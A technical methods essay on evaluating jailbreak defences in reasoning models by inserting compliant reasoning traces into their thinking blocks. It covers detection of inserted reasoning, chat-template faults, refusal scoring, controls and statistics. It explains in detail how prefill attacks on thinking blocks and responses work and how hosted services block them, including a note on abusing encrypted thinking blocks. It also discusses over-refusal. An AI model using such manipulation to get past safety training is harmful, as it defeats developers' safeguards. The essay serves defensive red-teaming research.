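$$\bar{s}(r') = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{defended}}(r'_t \mid x, r'_{<t}),$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the trace $r'$ and $r'_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The figure to compare it with is the same average for reasoning that the defended model writes itself. Shah and colleagues do not report this. If the traces surprised the ACT models much more than the BCT models, the two would not have faced an equally plausible text even though the words were identical.

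### Length, explicitness and harmful content

The gradual rise in the hint experiment suggests that a longer trace has a stronger effect. In the static test, Shah and colleagues capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens for most models and 4,096 for Phi-4-reasoning, so it may have received much longer traces than the others. Reporting the trace lengths, and separate refusal rates for short and long traces, would show whether length affects refusal.

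Traces also differ in how explicit the decision to comply is. Some include a statement that the request is acceptable and that the model will answer, while others start outlining the response without one. The trace in Shah and colleagues' example of the teacher's lesson does a little of both. An explicit decision is easier for a judge to verify, and it makes a later refusal a clearer contradiction.

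Traces that already contain part of the harmful answer are the hardest to handle. Reasoning models often draft their answers while thinking, and a defended model can comply more easily by copying such a draft without working anything out. But a draft that spells out what the user wants also reveals the harmful request that the jailbreak disguised. The defended model may then refuse because of the harmful content in its thinking block, and it did not decide on such a refusal before the reasoning. This could be one reason the ACT version of Gemma-4-E4B-it apparently refused more often with compliant reasoning inserted than with its own.

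An experimenter can sort the traces by whether they contain usable harmful content and report the two groups separately. Traces that never had such content are better than traces with it cut out, because the cuts would leave gaps that make the text less natural. The judge should score only the response, as the StrongReject classifier did in the static test, or it may count material the experimenter inserted against the defended model. Traces with harmful content are also dangerous to publish.

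### Whether models detect inserted reasoning

A model that can tell it did not write the reasoning might refuse for that reason alone. Wang and colleagues measured how often models can tell. They used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, because harmful text can cause a refusal whether or not the model detects the insertion. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same answer to seven rephrasings. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its response, or an earlier turn of the conversation. The text argued for or against the model's usual choice.

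The two measurements were detection, which is whether the model says, when asked afterward, that some of its earlier text was not its own, and resistance, which is whether its final answer departs from the position the inserted text took. When the inserted reasoning opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the insertion about 35% of the time and resisted it 48.6% of the time. It never disowned text it had written. When it could reason before answering the follow-up question, it detected nearly all the insertions.

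These figures probably overstate how often a model would detect inserted reasoning in a real thinking block. Wang and colleagues could not prefill Opus 4.5's hidden reasoning, so they put a visible thinking tag in its response. In 97% of the cases where Opus 4.5 detected inserted reasoning, it gave an unusual structure as a reason, nearly always meaning the tag. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost no inserted reasoning, and they are closer to the models in the refusal test because they are open-weight.

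Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, also found that the open-weight models they tested were poor at detecting changes to their reasoning. They tested four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, on science, humanities and mathematics questions. They altered half of the chains of thought and warned the models of possible changes. Accuracy was mostly only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, even when the researchers deleted half the reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance. The models also detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they were noticing general oddities rather than recognizing their own style.

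Refusals may be a harder case, because a compliant trace changes what the model does. Napa and colleagues cite informal 2025 experiments by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, in which models rarely flagged edits to their reasoning but did so more often when an edit contradicted instructions or affected a decision.

A model may also react to foreign text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this through entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many:

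$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. They had five chat models read one another's answers to 20 prompts, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, so it may be weak or missing in Qwen3-1.7B and small in Qwen3-8B. They also found that entropy rose when they prefilled a response with a topic the model had not been going to choose, even though the model itself had written the words in answer to another prompt.

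G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B whether they had prefilled its response, and traced part of its answer to information it had stored while reading the user's prompt. For instance, when asked to think of a food, the model chose one before it began to write, and it could report a prefill about a different food. When they replaced the stored information with that from a prompt asking for the prefilled food, the model stopped reporting the prefill. The replacement worked even after the response was complete, so the model apparently compares its plan with the text only when asked.

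Detection therefore may not always spoil the refusal test. If a defended model refuses because the trace sounds like a different model, we learn nothing about when it decided. But if it refuses because the trace conflicts with a plan to refuse that it formed while reading the request, then it decided before reasoning, which is what the test is meant to find. If the model reports only that the text was inserted, we cannot distinguish the two cases.

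### Reporting detection and resistance separately

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately because the two were almost uncorrelated across models and conditions (a correlation of 0.08). Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text, which Wang and colleagues showed by having other models rephrase the inserted passages without changing the argument. The table gives odds ratios for the four models that detected insertions at above-chance rates. A value of 1 means no effect, and higher values mean the feature made detection or resistance more likely.

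| Model | Detection: opposes preference | Detection: foreign style | Resistance: opposes preference | Resistance: foreign style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

A foreign style made the Claude models much more likely to detect the prefill but hardly changed their resistance, which depended on whether the text opposed the model's preference. If refusals behave like preferences, a foreign style should not cause many refusals by itself. But refusals may well behave differently, because safety training may have taught a model to be suspicious in ways that a choice between two kinds of video game does not trigger.

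In a refusal test, refusal counts as resistance, and a follow-up question can measure whether the model detected the inserted reasoning. The question has to come after the response, because raising the possibility earlier could increase resistance. When Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 in advance that someone might have inserted text, its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. The experimenter should also ask the model about reasoning it did write, to find out how often it disowns its own text.

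A high detection rate among refusals would not prove that detection caused them. When a model refuses after compliant reasoning, the mismatch between its response and its thinking block is itself a clue that the reasoning was prefilled. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited such a mismatch, for example when its thinking had favoured saltwater and its answer was freshwater.

Formatting can also reveal an insertion. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the evaluation software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that it had not written the messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often it denied writing them. A doubled marker or a missing line break could likewise expose an insertion in a thinking block, so it is worth comparing the inserted string, token by token, with one the model wrote.

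The rephrasing experiment would work for refusals with little change. Another model would rewrite each compliant trace in its own style, keeping the argument and length the same, and the experimenter would compare refusal rates after the original and rewritten traces. If the defended model refuses much more often after the rewritten traces, the unfamiliar style is causing some of the refusals. If the rates are about equal, style probably explains few of the refusals after the undefended parent's traces, which are closer to the defended model's own writing.

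## Where the inserted text should end

Once experimenters have a compliant trace, they must decide where the inserted text stops. Shah and colleagues used three end points, which keep the same trace $r'$ but leave the model a different part of the output to write.

- In a closed prefill, the thinking block has ended and the model writes the response $a$ from $p(a \mid x, r')$. This tests what the model does when it cannot reason further.
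- In an open prefill, the closing marker is missing. The model can add reasoning $r''$ from $p(r'' \mid x, r')$ before it writes a response from $p(a \mid x, r', r'')$. This tests whether it corrects the compliant reasoning.
- In a response prefill, the first $k$ tokens of a compliant response follow the closed block, and the model writes the rest from $p(a_{>k} \mid x, r', a'_{\leq k})$. This tests whether it reverses an answer it appears to have begun.

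The closed prefill gives the cleanest comparison of two defended models, because both have exactly the same text in context when they generate the first word of the response. In an open prefill, each model continues the reasoning itself, so the texts diverge, and a difference in refusals may only mean that one model is better at catching mistakes in its reasoning. Even after a closed prefill, a model can deliberate in the response itself.

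### The open and response prefills on Qwen3-8B

Shah and colleagues ran the open and response prefills only on the ACT version of Qwen3-8B. With the open prefill, the model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens before rejecting it, and refused in 95% of cases. The response prefill added the first sentence of the undefended model's compliant response, and the ACT version refused all 82 requests.

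The response prefill is stronger than the closed prefill, as they say, because it adds more compliant text. They also call the open prefill stronger, but it adds no text and gives the model a chance to reconsider, so one might expect more refusals. If the open-prefill test also used 82 requests, 95% means about 78 refusals, four fewer than with the response prefill. If only those four requests differed, they would all differ in the same direction by chance about one time in eight, so the gap is no evidence that letting the model keep reasoning weakened the defence.

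The undefended model had stopped reasoning where the inserted trace ends. If Shah and colleagues collected the traces by always picking the most probable token, as in their static test of this model, the undefended model would close the reasoning block immediately when given its own trace back. The ACT version continued the block, but this doesn't show whether the extra tokens led it to refuse or it was already going to refuse before generating them.

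Shah and colleagues report neither variant for BCT. The open prefill would be especially informative for BCT, because it trains a model to write reasoning that recognises harm. A BCT model that complies after a closed prefill might refuse if it could add a few hundred tokens of its own reasoning.

The response prefill should also be tested at more than one length. Qi and colleagues found that safety-trained models without reasoning gave more harmful continuations as the inserted opening grew. Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 80 tokens, instead of using only a single sentence, would show whether the ACT model stops recovering at some length. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) found in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that where inserted text ends can change the outcome, and that models differ widely in susceptibility.

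### What the transcripts look like

A refusal after a closed prefill is easy to recognise because the thinking block ends with a plan to help, but the response opens by declining, often without mentioning the plan. A compliant response is an ordinary answer that follows the trace's outline. Some responses fall in between, keeping the trace's framing but leaving out anything dangerous, for instance by describing a drug's risks but not how to make it. A hurried reader may count these as compliance because they follow smoothly from the trace.

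In an open prefill, the ACT model typically went on planning its answer, then changed its mind, decided against helping and refused. Other patterns are possible. A model may close the block at once, which makes the result equivalent to that of a closed prefill. It may also keep planning to comply and then refuse in the response anyway. The experimenter should therefore record whether the reasoning turned, as well as whether the model refused. If $T$ means that the added reasoning turns against complying, the refusal rate is

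$$P(\text{refuse}) = P(T)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid T) + P(\neg T)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid \neg T).$$

A model that always corrects its reasoning can have the same refusal rate as one that ignores its reasoning, and only the separate terms distinguish them.

The added reasoning may contain harmful material even when the response refuses. OpenAI warns that GPT-OSS's chain of thought does not meet the same safety standards as its responses and advises developers not to show it to users. So a refusal after 342 tokens of planning may protect a user who sees only the response, but not one who can read the thinking block.

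After a response prefill, the model reverses itself in the visible answer, refusing right after the inserted sentence that offers help. A program that looks for refusals only in the opening words will miss this unless the experimenter removes the inserted sentence first.

### The exact string for each model

Each end point requires a particular string of text and markers, which depends on the model's template.

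| End point | Qwen3 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Open prefill | Opening think tag, trace | Header for the "analysis" channel, trace |
| Closed prefill | As above, then closing think tag and a blank line | As above, then end marker and a new assistant header for the "final" channel |
| Response prefill | As for closed, then the first words of the response | As for closed, then the first words of the response |

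The second header in GPT-OSS is easy to forget, but the end marker alone does not end the reasoning. OpenAI explains that the model may write several reasoning messages in a row, each with its own end marker, so if the inserted text stops at an end marker, the model can start another reasoning message.

GPT-OSS's system message also sets a reasoning level (low, medium or high) and usually gives the current date. Both should be the same when the undefended model writes the trace and when the defended model receives it, because otherwise the two models are responding to different prompts.

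Experimenters usually pass a list of messages to software that applies the template, rather than typing these strings by hand. Transformers, a widely used library for running open-weight models, has one setting that starts a new assistant message and another that continues the last one. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains the library, a prefill needs the second setting, and using both causes an error. By default, the software closes the thinking block and continues the response. To leave the block open, the experimenter has to name the field that holds the reasoning.

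### Templates that drop or reopen the thinking block

Faults that produce no error message are more dangerous. Many occur because templates remove old reasoning to save space in long conversations. As Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains, the Qwen3 template finds the user's latest message and strips the thinking blocks from all assistant messages before it. An inserted trace comes after the user's request, so the template keeps it at first. But if the experimenter then asks the model whether it wrote its own reasoning, that question becomes the latest user message, and the template removes the trace before the model can read it and answer.

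GPT-OSS has a similar rule, and it can spoil a response prefill. vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, removes every reasoning message that comes before the last message in the final channel. The opening words of a compliant response count as a final message, so when an experimenter supplies the trace and those words as chat messages, vLLM deletes the trace and the model receives only the opening words.

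A closed prefill can fail in vLLM for a different reason. vLLM creates a final message only if there is response text. If the response is empty, the trace stays in place, but the model can still write another reasoning message.

Some chat templates delete reasoning even from the message that the model is about to continue. In *Tokenizer config's chat_template removes everything ...*, Hugging Face user jamesbraza pointed out that a template for one of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models discards everything up to the closing think tag. An experimenter who puts a trace, a closing tag and the start of a response into one message would lose the trace.

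These deletions tend to make a defence look better than it is. A defended model that never receives the compliant trace is less likely to comply, and its refusals look the same as successful resistance.

Templates can also open a second thinking block. The template for QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from Qwen's developers, opens a block every time it starts an assistant message. If the experimenter supplies the trace as a finished message and asks for a new one, the model gets an empty block and can reason again from scratch. Templates also differ between Qwen models. In older ones the model writes the opening think tag itself, while newer ones supply it, and vLLM's *qwen3 reasoning parser* has to handle both. Insertion code that works for one Qwen model may therefore omit the tag or duplicate it on the next.

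### Thinking that never closes

An open prefill can also fail because the model may never finish reasoning. Shah and colleagues found that Phi-4-reasoning often fell into endless loops when it always picked the most probable token, so they switched to random sampling for that model, at a temperature of 0.8.

If the model reaches its token limit while still thinking, vLLM returns the unfinished reasoning and no response. A scorer that searches for refusal phrases would count the empty response as compliance, and one that searches for harmful content would count it as safe. Such runs should be counted separately. The limit should also be high, because the average of 342 added tokens means some runs were probably much longer, and the model still needs room for its response.

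### Checks before the experiment

The most direct check is to read what the model receives. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that input in the wrong format can cause cascading problems in the output. After the software has applied the template, the experimenter should convert the final tokens back to text with the special markers visible. The complete trace should appear once, after a single opening marker, and the text should stop at the intended place. A short program can check this for every request, though somebody should still read a few in full.

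It's best to apply the template and tokenise the text in one step. Hugging Face notes that doing these separately can duplicate special tokens.

Another check is to give a model its own reasoning back. The model answers a request normally, producing reasoning $r$ and response $a$. The experimenter then inserts $r$ with the same code that will insert the compliant traces, and the model writes the response again. If it always picks the most probable token, the response should return almost word for word, allowing for small numerical differences between runs. With random sampling, individual responses will vary, but

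$$\sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r) = p(a \mid x),$$

so the refusal rate over many samples should match the model's usual rate. A clear difference means that the insertion has changed something besides the origin of the text. The requests should include some that the model refuses and some that it answers.

This check can miss a deleted trace, because a model that refuses a request after reasoning may also refuse it without reasoning. The experimenter can detect the deletion by asking a harmless question whose answer appears only in the trace. For example, the user asks the model to think of a number between 1 and 10,000, and the inserted reasoning contains the choice 4,816. A response of 4,816 shows that the trace reached the model. If the response gives a different number, the experimenter should recheck the input.

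If the prefill closes the reasoning block, the model's output should contain no thinking markers and no new reasoning message. If either appears, the block was still open or the template opened another.

### Who can run the test

The test requires writing text into the model's thinking block, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. A hosted version of the same model may not allow this if the provider accepts only chat messages and applies its own template. A service that accepts raw text or tokens does allow it.

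Many commercial services don't allow users to prefill the chain of thought. OpenAI says its hosted models won't offer raw chain of thought through its Chat Completions interface for now. Anthropic ended prefilling with Claude 4.6. In the February 5, 2026 entry of its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 "does not support prefilling assistant messages".

The test was not possible on Claude's real thinking block before then either. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* allowed prefilling only when extended thinking, its name for the reasoning mode, was off, so users could write the start of a response but not the reasoning before it.

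Users of these services also can't forge a thinking block. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that the service uses the encrypted text to verify that Claude generated the block. Anthropic's rule tying each block to its original conversation applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic introduced the rule to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning. Without the rule, a user could edit the text before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

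An attempt on a hosted model may also fail without a visible sign. If a thinking block comes from another model or account and the current one cannot read it, Anthropic's service drops the block and answers without it. Software between the user and the model can also hide a failure. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix that adds a user message whenever a conversation with one of these models ends in an assistant message. The request then succeeds, but Claude starts a new reply instead of continuing the inserted text.

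## Scoring, controls and a worked example

Once the inserted text has reached the model intact, the experimenter must decide which responses count as refusals. Different scoring methods can give refusal rates tens of percentage points apart for the same responses, and a method may score one defence more harshly than another. Even an accurate rate is hard to interpret on its own. A model may refuse after a compliant trace because it refuses almost everything, or comply because its defence was weak even without the inserted text.

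### Matching refusal phrases

The simplest method is to search the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't". Shah and colleagues scored their steering experiments this way, and the "heuristic refusal rate" in their prefilling experiment is probably the same measure.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested phrase matching on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They labelled its responses to 50 harmful instructions as refusals or non-refusals by hand, then compared their labels with those of two automatic methods. The phrase list recognised every non-refusal but only 36% of the refusals, for an overall accuracy of 68%. A guard model, a language model trained to classify text for safety, recognised 84% of the refusals and 88% of the non-refusals, for an overall accuracy of 86%. These percentages fit an even split of 25 refusals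 and 25 non-refusals, which would mean the phrase list found 9 of the 25 refusals. With so small a sample, the true share of refusals it recognises could be anywhere from 20% to 55%.

To see what such errors do to a result, let $R$ be the true refusal rate, $s$ the share of refusals that the method recognises, and $f$ the share of other responses that it mistakes for refusals. The measured rate is

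$$R_{\text{measured}} = sR + f(1-R).$$

With Yang and colleagues' phrase list, $s$ is 0.36 and $f$ is 0, so a model that refused every request would score 36%. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$. A true difference of 50 points would be measured as 18 points with the phrase list and 36 points with the guard model.

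But $s$ and $f$ may well differ between models. Shah and colleagues measured refusal rates of at least 98% for the ACT versions, so their method must have detected nearly all of those models' refusals, which apparently tend to open with a stock phrase. The BCT versions may have worded their refusals differently, and any refusal the list missed would have counted as compliance, so some of the gap between ACT and BCT could come from the scoring.

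Phrase lists also make the opposite mistake, because compliant answers can contain refusal phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) prints one common list and tests it on 1,040 responses to an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. The list includes "never" and "is not", and a match anywhere in the response counts as a refusal. Human readers judged 48 of the attacks successful. The list missed 7 of those, presumably because the harmful answers contained one of its phrases, and wrongly counted 27 failed attacks as successes.

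Looking only at the start of the response avoids many false matches. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, a filter flagged 67 responses in one dataset. In 54 of them the matched phrase came at the beginning, and all 54 were refusals. In the other 13 it came later, and 4 of those were substantive answers. But a rule limited to the opening words misses refusals that start politely or by discussing the topic.

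Phrase lists are particularly risky for the harmless requests that the controls below require. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) applied a standard list to 4.2 million ordinary instructions and answers. A judge model had rated 81% of the flagged answers compliant five times out of five, which shows how often "I cannot" occurs in normal answers. The list also missed 94% of the answers that the judge had consistently rated noncompliant, though this is a harsh test because most of those answers failed to give the user what they wanted for reasons other than safety.

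### The StrongREJECT score

StrongREJECT measures how useful a response would be to someone with a harmful goal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many supposed jailbreaks produced responses that did not refuse but contained nothing of use. A language model reads the harmful request and the response, decides whether the response refuses, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The ratings are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the score is

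$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A refusal has the value 1 for "refused", so its score is zero.

Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, because it gave the maximum score to anything that wasn't an explicit refusal. The version of StrongREJECT that Shah and colleagues used, a small model fine-tuned to imitate the original scorer, was off by only 0.02 on average. Its individual scores were less exact, differing from human ratings by an average of 0.24 on responses that people rated at least somewhat harmful. That difference is enough to move many responses across the cut-off of 0.5.

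Later comparisons also support the method. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six evaluators on 400 human-labeled responses. StrongREJECT, in its original form with a Qwen model as the judge, agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time, and a classifier from the HarmBench project agreed 88.3%. The best evaluator, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, reached 92.3%.

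However, a weak model can get a low StrongREJECT score without refusing, because it may try to help and produce something vague or wrong. This may happen often, since Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. A useless answer and a refusal are about equally good for a developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous, but they are opposite results in the prefilling test, because a model that tries to help has followed the compliant trace.

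### Guard models and human readers

WildGuard, a widely used guard model, labels whether a response refuses separately from whether it is harmful. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, checked its refusal label on 383 responses that billion-parameter models gave to jailbreaks. WildGuard classed 55% of the responses as compliant, compared with 30% for human readers. It recognised 98% of the responses that were actually compliant, but only 53% of those it classed as compliant were. An experimenter who relied on it alone could mistake a robust defence for a fragile one.

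Other judges make the opposite mistake. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the majority vote of three automatic judges matched the majority of human readers on 45 of 50 responses. In all five disagreements, the judges labelled the response a refusal and most of the readers did not. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight disagreements between its automatic judges and a human reader, and in seven of them the judges labelled compliance as refusal. No single correction would work for all judges, so the experimenter has to label a sample of responses from the experiment itself, ideally enough to estimate the error rates separately for each defended model.

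Using several judges helps. Ri and colleagues had four guard models vote and counted a response as a refusal if at least three agreed. Disagreement between judges also shows which responses a person should read. In Chang and colleagues' first audit, WildGuard was correct about 91% to 94% of the time when a second guard model agreed with it, but only about 40% of the time when they disagreed. Running one judge repeatedly can also reveal borderline responses. Glass and Miron ran theirs five times, and more than half of the responses labeled noncompliant at least once did not get that label every time.

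Human readers need a rule for responses that sound helpful but withhold what the user asked for. The instructions in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) class these as refusals. Chang and colleagues similarly count a response as a refusal if it keeps the framing of the request but leaves out the requested content. This includes harmless overviews that a hurried reader may mistake for compliance. Chang and colleagues' readers also had separate labels for harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text.

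The readers should not know which model wrote a response or what was in its thinking block. Two people should independently label at least part of the sample, because readers also disagree. The two readers in Chang and colleagues' first audit disagreed on 227 of 1,200 responses before discussing them, although some of those disagreements were about the type of compliance, not refusal.

### Responses that refuse and comply

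A phrase list counts a response that opens with an apology as a refusal, even if the response then gives the harmful information. StrongREJECT can make the same mistake, because it scores a response zero whenever its judge decides that the response refused, regardless of what follows the refusal.

Such responses are uncommon but not rare. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of filters that screen a model's input, separate judges scored refusal and harm, and 259 of 5,000 responses (about 5%) were both refusals and harmful. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) examined 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful requests, and classed 9 of them as mixed or leaky refusals. If 5% of the ACT models' apparent refusals had also been harmful, the models' rate of safe refusal would have been about 93% instead of 98%.

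It is therefore best to record refusal and harm separately, which gives four outcomes: refusal without harm, harm without refusal, both, and neither. When a response contains both, the refusal has failed as a safety measure, though the model showed some tendency to refuse. A response with neither may be evasive or just poor, and a person should read it. The harm label probably needs more human checking than the refusal label. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two automatic judges agreed with the human labels on 182 and 183 of 185 responses for refusal, but on only 178 and 177 for unsafe compliance.

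### Controls

The controls vary the model, the contents of the thinking block and the request one at a time. Let $R(m, t)$ be the share of requests that model $m$ refuses when its thinking block contains trace $t$. The main result is $R(D, c)$, where $D$ is the defended model and $c$ is the compliant trace. All comparisons should use the same requests and scoring method, since they subtract one rate from another.

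The defended model's rate with its own trace, $R(D, \text{own})$, measures how well the defence works when nobody interferes with the reasoning. Without this baseline, a low rate after the compliant trace could just mean that the defence was already weak, as it was for some BCT models in the first experiment.

The refusal rate of the undefended model with the compliant trace, $R(U, c)$, should be close to zero, because that model generated the trace itself. A high rate suggests a fault in the inserted string or in the scoring.

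The undefended model should also receive a refusing trace (reasoning that concludes against helping), which can be taken from the defended model's own reasoning about the same request. If the undefended model then refuses, its responses follow the inserted reasoning, at least toward refusal. If it still complies, its responses may not depend much on the contents of the thinking block. A defended model made from it may then ignore a compliant trace for the same reason, regardless of what the safety training did.

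An empty thinking block shows what the defended model does without reasoning. If the model refuses as often with an empty block as with a compliant trace, it doesn't need reasoning to refuse, and the trace had little effect. If the model complies with an empty block but refuses after the compliant trace, something in the trace, such as a draft of the harmful answer, is causing the refusal.

An empty reasoning block is a normal input for Qwen3, but GPT-OSS-20B may behave oddly without reasoning. Even so, removing the reasoning often changes little. Ri and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt from each of four undefended models, with and without thinking. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful.

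The last control pairs compliant traces with requests that look harmful but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest, one of the test sets in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, has 250 such harmless prompts and 200 that a model should refuse. The undefended model's ordinary reasoning about a harmless request is already a compliant trace. If the defended model refuses many of these harmless requests, its refusals of harmful ones may be blanket refusals, made regardless of harm.

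Some of the harmless requests should use the same kinds of disguise as the jailbreaks. In Shah and colleagues' training data, every disguised request was harmful and the harmless instructions were plain. A model could reduce its training loss on this data by learning to treat any elaborate role-play as a harmful request, and testing it only with plain harmless questions would not reveal this.

Blanket refusal is a realistic concern. Ri and colleagues tested six training-based defences on Qwen3-8B, though not ACT or BCT. The undefended model refused 6% of harmless prompts, and the defended versions refused 28% to 45.5%. Shah and colleagues give MMLU scores but no over-refusal rates for their jailbreak-trained models. Of the controls described here, they report only the defended models' results when those models generate their own reasoning.

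### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter has 100 jailbreaks that an undefended model answered, together with the compliant traces. The experimenter trains two defended versions of the model, X and Y, and measures these refusal rates in per cent:

| Thinking block | Undefended | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own trace | 2 | 97 | 97 |
| Compliant trace | 2 | 96 | 35 |

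The undefended model's two entries are the same because its own trace is the compliant trace.

With their own reasoning, X and Y look equally safe. The trace effect is the number of points a defended model loses when the compliant trace replaces its own:

$$R(D, \text{own}) - R(D, c).$$

It is 97 − 96 = 1 point for X and 97 − 35 = 62 points for Y. The training effect with the trace fixed compares the defended model with the undefended one when both have the same compliant reasoning:

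$$R(D, c) - R(U, c).$$

It is 96 − 2 = 94 points for X and 35 − 2 = 33 points for Y.

For each defence, the two effects add up to 95 points, the total improvement over the undefended model. X keeps nearly all of its improvement when the reasoning changes, but Y loses about two thirds. Y still refuses 33 points more often than the undefended model, so its defence does not exist only in its reasoning.

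The split would be different if the experimenter held a refusing trace fixed instead. Suppose the undefended model refuses 90% of the requests when given Y's own reasoning. With that reasoning in place, Y's training adds only 7 points. The 33 points therefore measure the effect of Y's training with a compliant trace, not a fixed share of the defence.

Y's trace effect also combines two changes, because the experimenter has removed reasoning in favor of refusing and added reasoning in favor of complying. Testing Y with an empty thinking block separates the two. If Y refuses 80% of the requests with an empty block, removing its own reasoning lowers the refusal rate by 17 points, and adding the compliant reasoning lowers it by another 45.

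So far X looks like the better defence. Now the experimenter adds 100 harmless borderline requests with compliant traces. X refuses 40 of them and Y refuses 5.

X still reacts to harm, because it refuses harmful requests 56 points more often than harmless ones, compared with 30 points for Y. But X's 96% refusal rate on harmful requests is no longer good evidence that it recognised nearly all of them as harmful, since some of those refusals may come from the same overcaution that makes it refuse 40% of harmless ones. A useless model that refused every request would score better than X on both measures, with a trace effect of zero and a training effect of 98 points.

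To learn more, the experimenter can let X reason for itself about the harmless requests. If X refuses only 8% of them, the inserted text is causing most of the mistaken refusals and may be causing some of the correct ones. If X still refuses 40%, it is overcautious in ordinary use as well. In that case, a developer whose users cannot prefill the thinking block would probably prefer Y, which refuses just as many harmful requests when it reasons for itself.

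### Confidence intervals

A refusal rate from a limited number of requests is only an estimate. The usual textbook interval fails when every response is a refusal, because its width shrinks to zero even for a handful of requests. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a measured rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

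with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. When all $n$ responses are refusals, the lower bound simplifies to $n/(n + z^2)$, or about $n/(n + 3.84)$.

Shah and colleagues' response-prefill test found 82 refusals out of 82, which gives a lower bound of 95.5%. The GPT-OSS-20B result may rest on only 12 out of 12, which gives a lower bound of 75.8%. A lower bound of 95% requires at least 73 requests with no failures, and a lower bound of 98% requires 189.

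In the worked example, the interval for the refusal rate after the compliant trace is 90% to 98% for X and 26% to 45% for Y, so the two models clearly differ. X's trace effect of 1 point is much less certain, with an interval of −5 to 7 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. The experimenter should also count how many requests changed outcome between the two traces. X failed to refuse 3 requests with its own trace and 4 with the compliant one. If the 3 are among the 4, only one request changed, but if there is no overlap, seven did.

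These intervals assume the requests are independent. If many of them share a jailbreak template, they may succeed or fail together, and the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also leave out differences between training runs. Chang and colleagues trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same safety data, changing only the order of the examples. On one set of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the refusal rates of two such models differed by 5.6 points. A difference of a few points between two defences, each trained once, may therefore be due to chance in training.

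### When to sample several responses

If the model always picks the most probable token, one response per trace is enough, because a second would be nearly identical. If it samples at random, as Phi-4-reasoning did in the first experiment, each request has its own probability of refusal, and a single response gives only a rough idea of it. With $n$ requests and $k$ responses to each, the variance of the measured refusal rate is

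$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{v}{nk},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the refusal probability between requests and $v$ is the average variance between responses to the same request. Extra responses reduce only the second term. Drawing 50 responses to each of 12 requests cannot make up for having only 12 requests.

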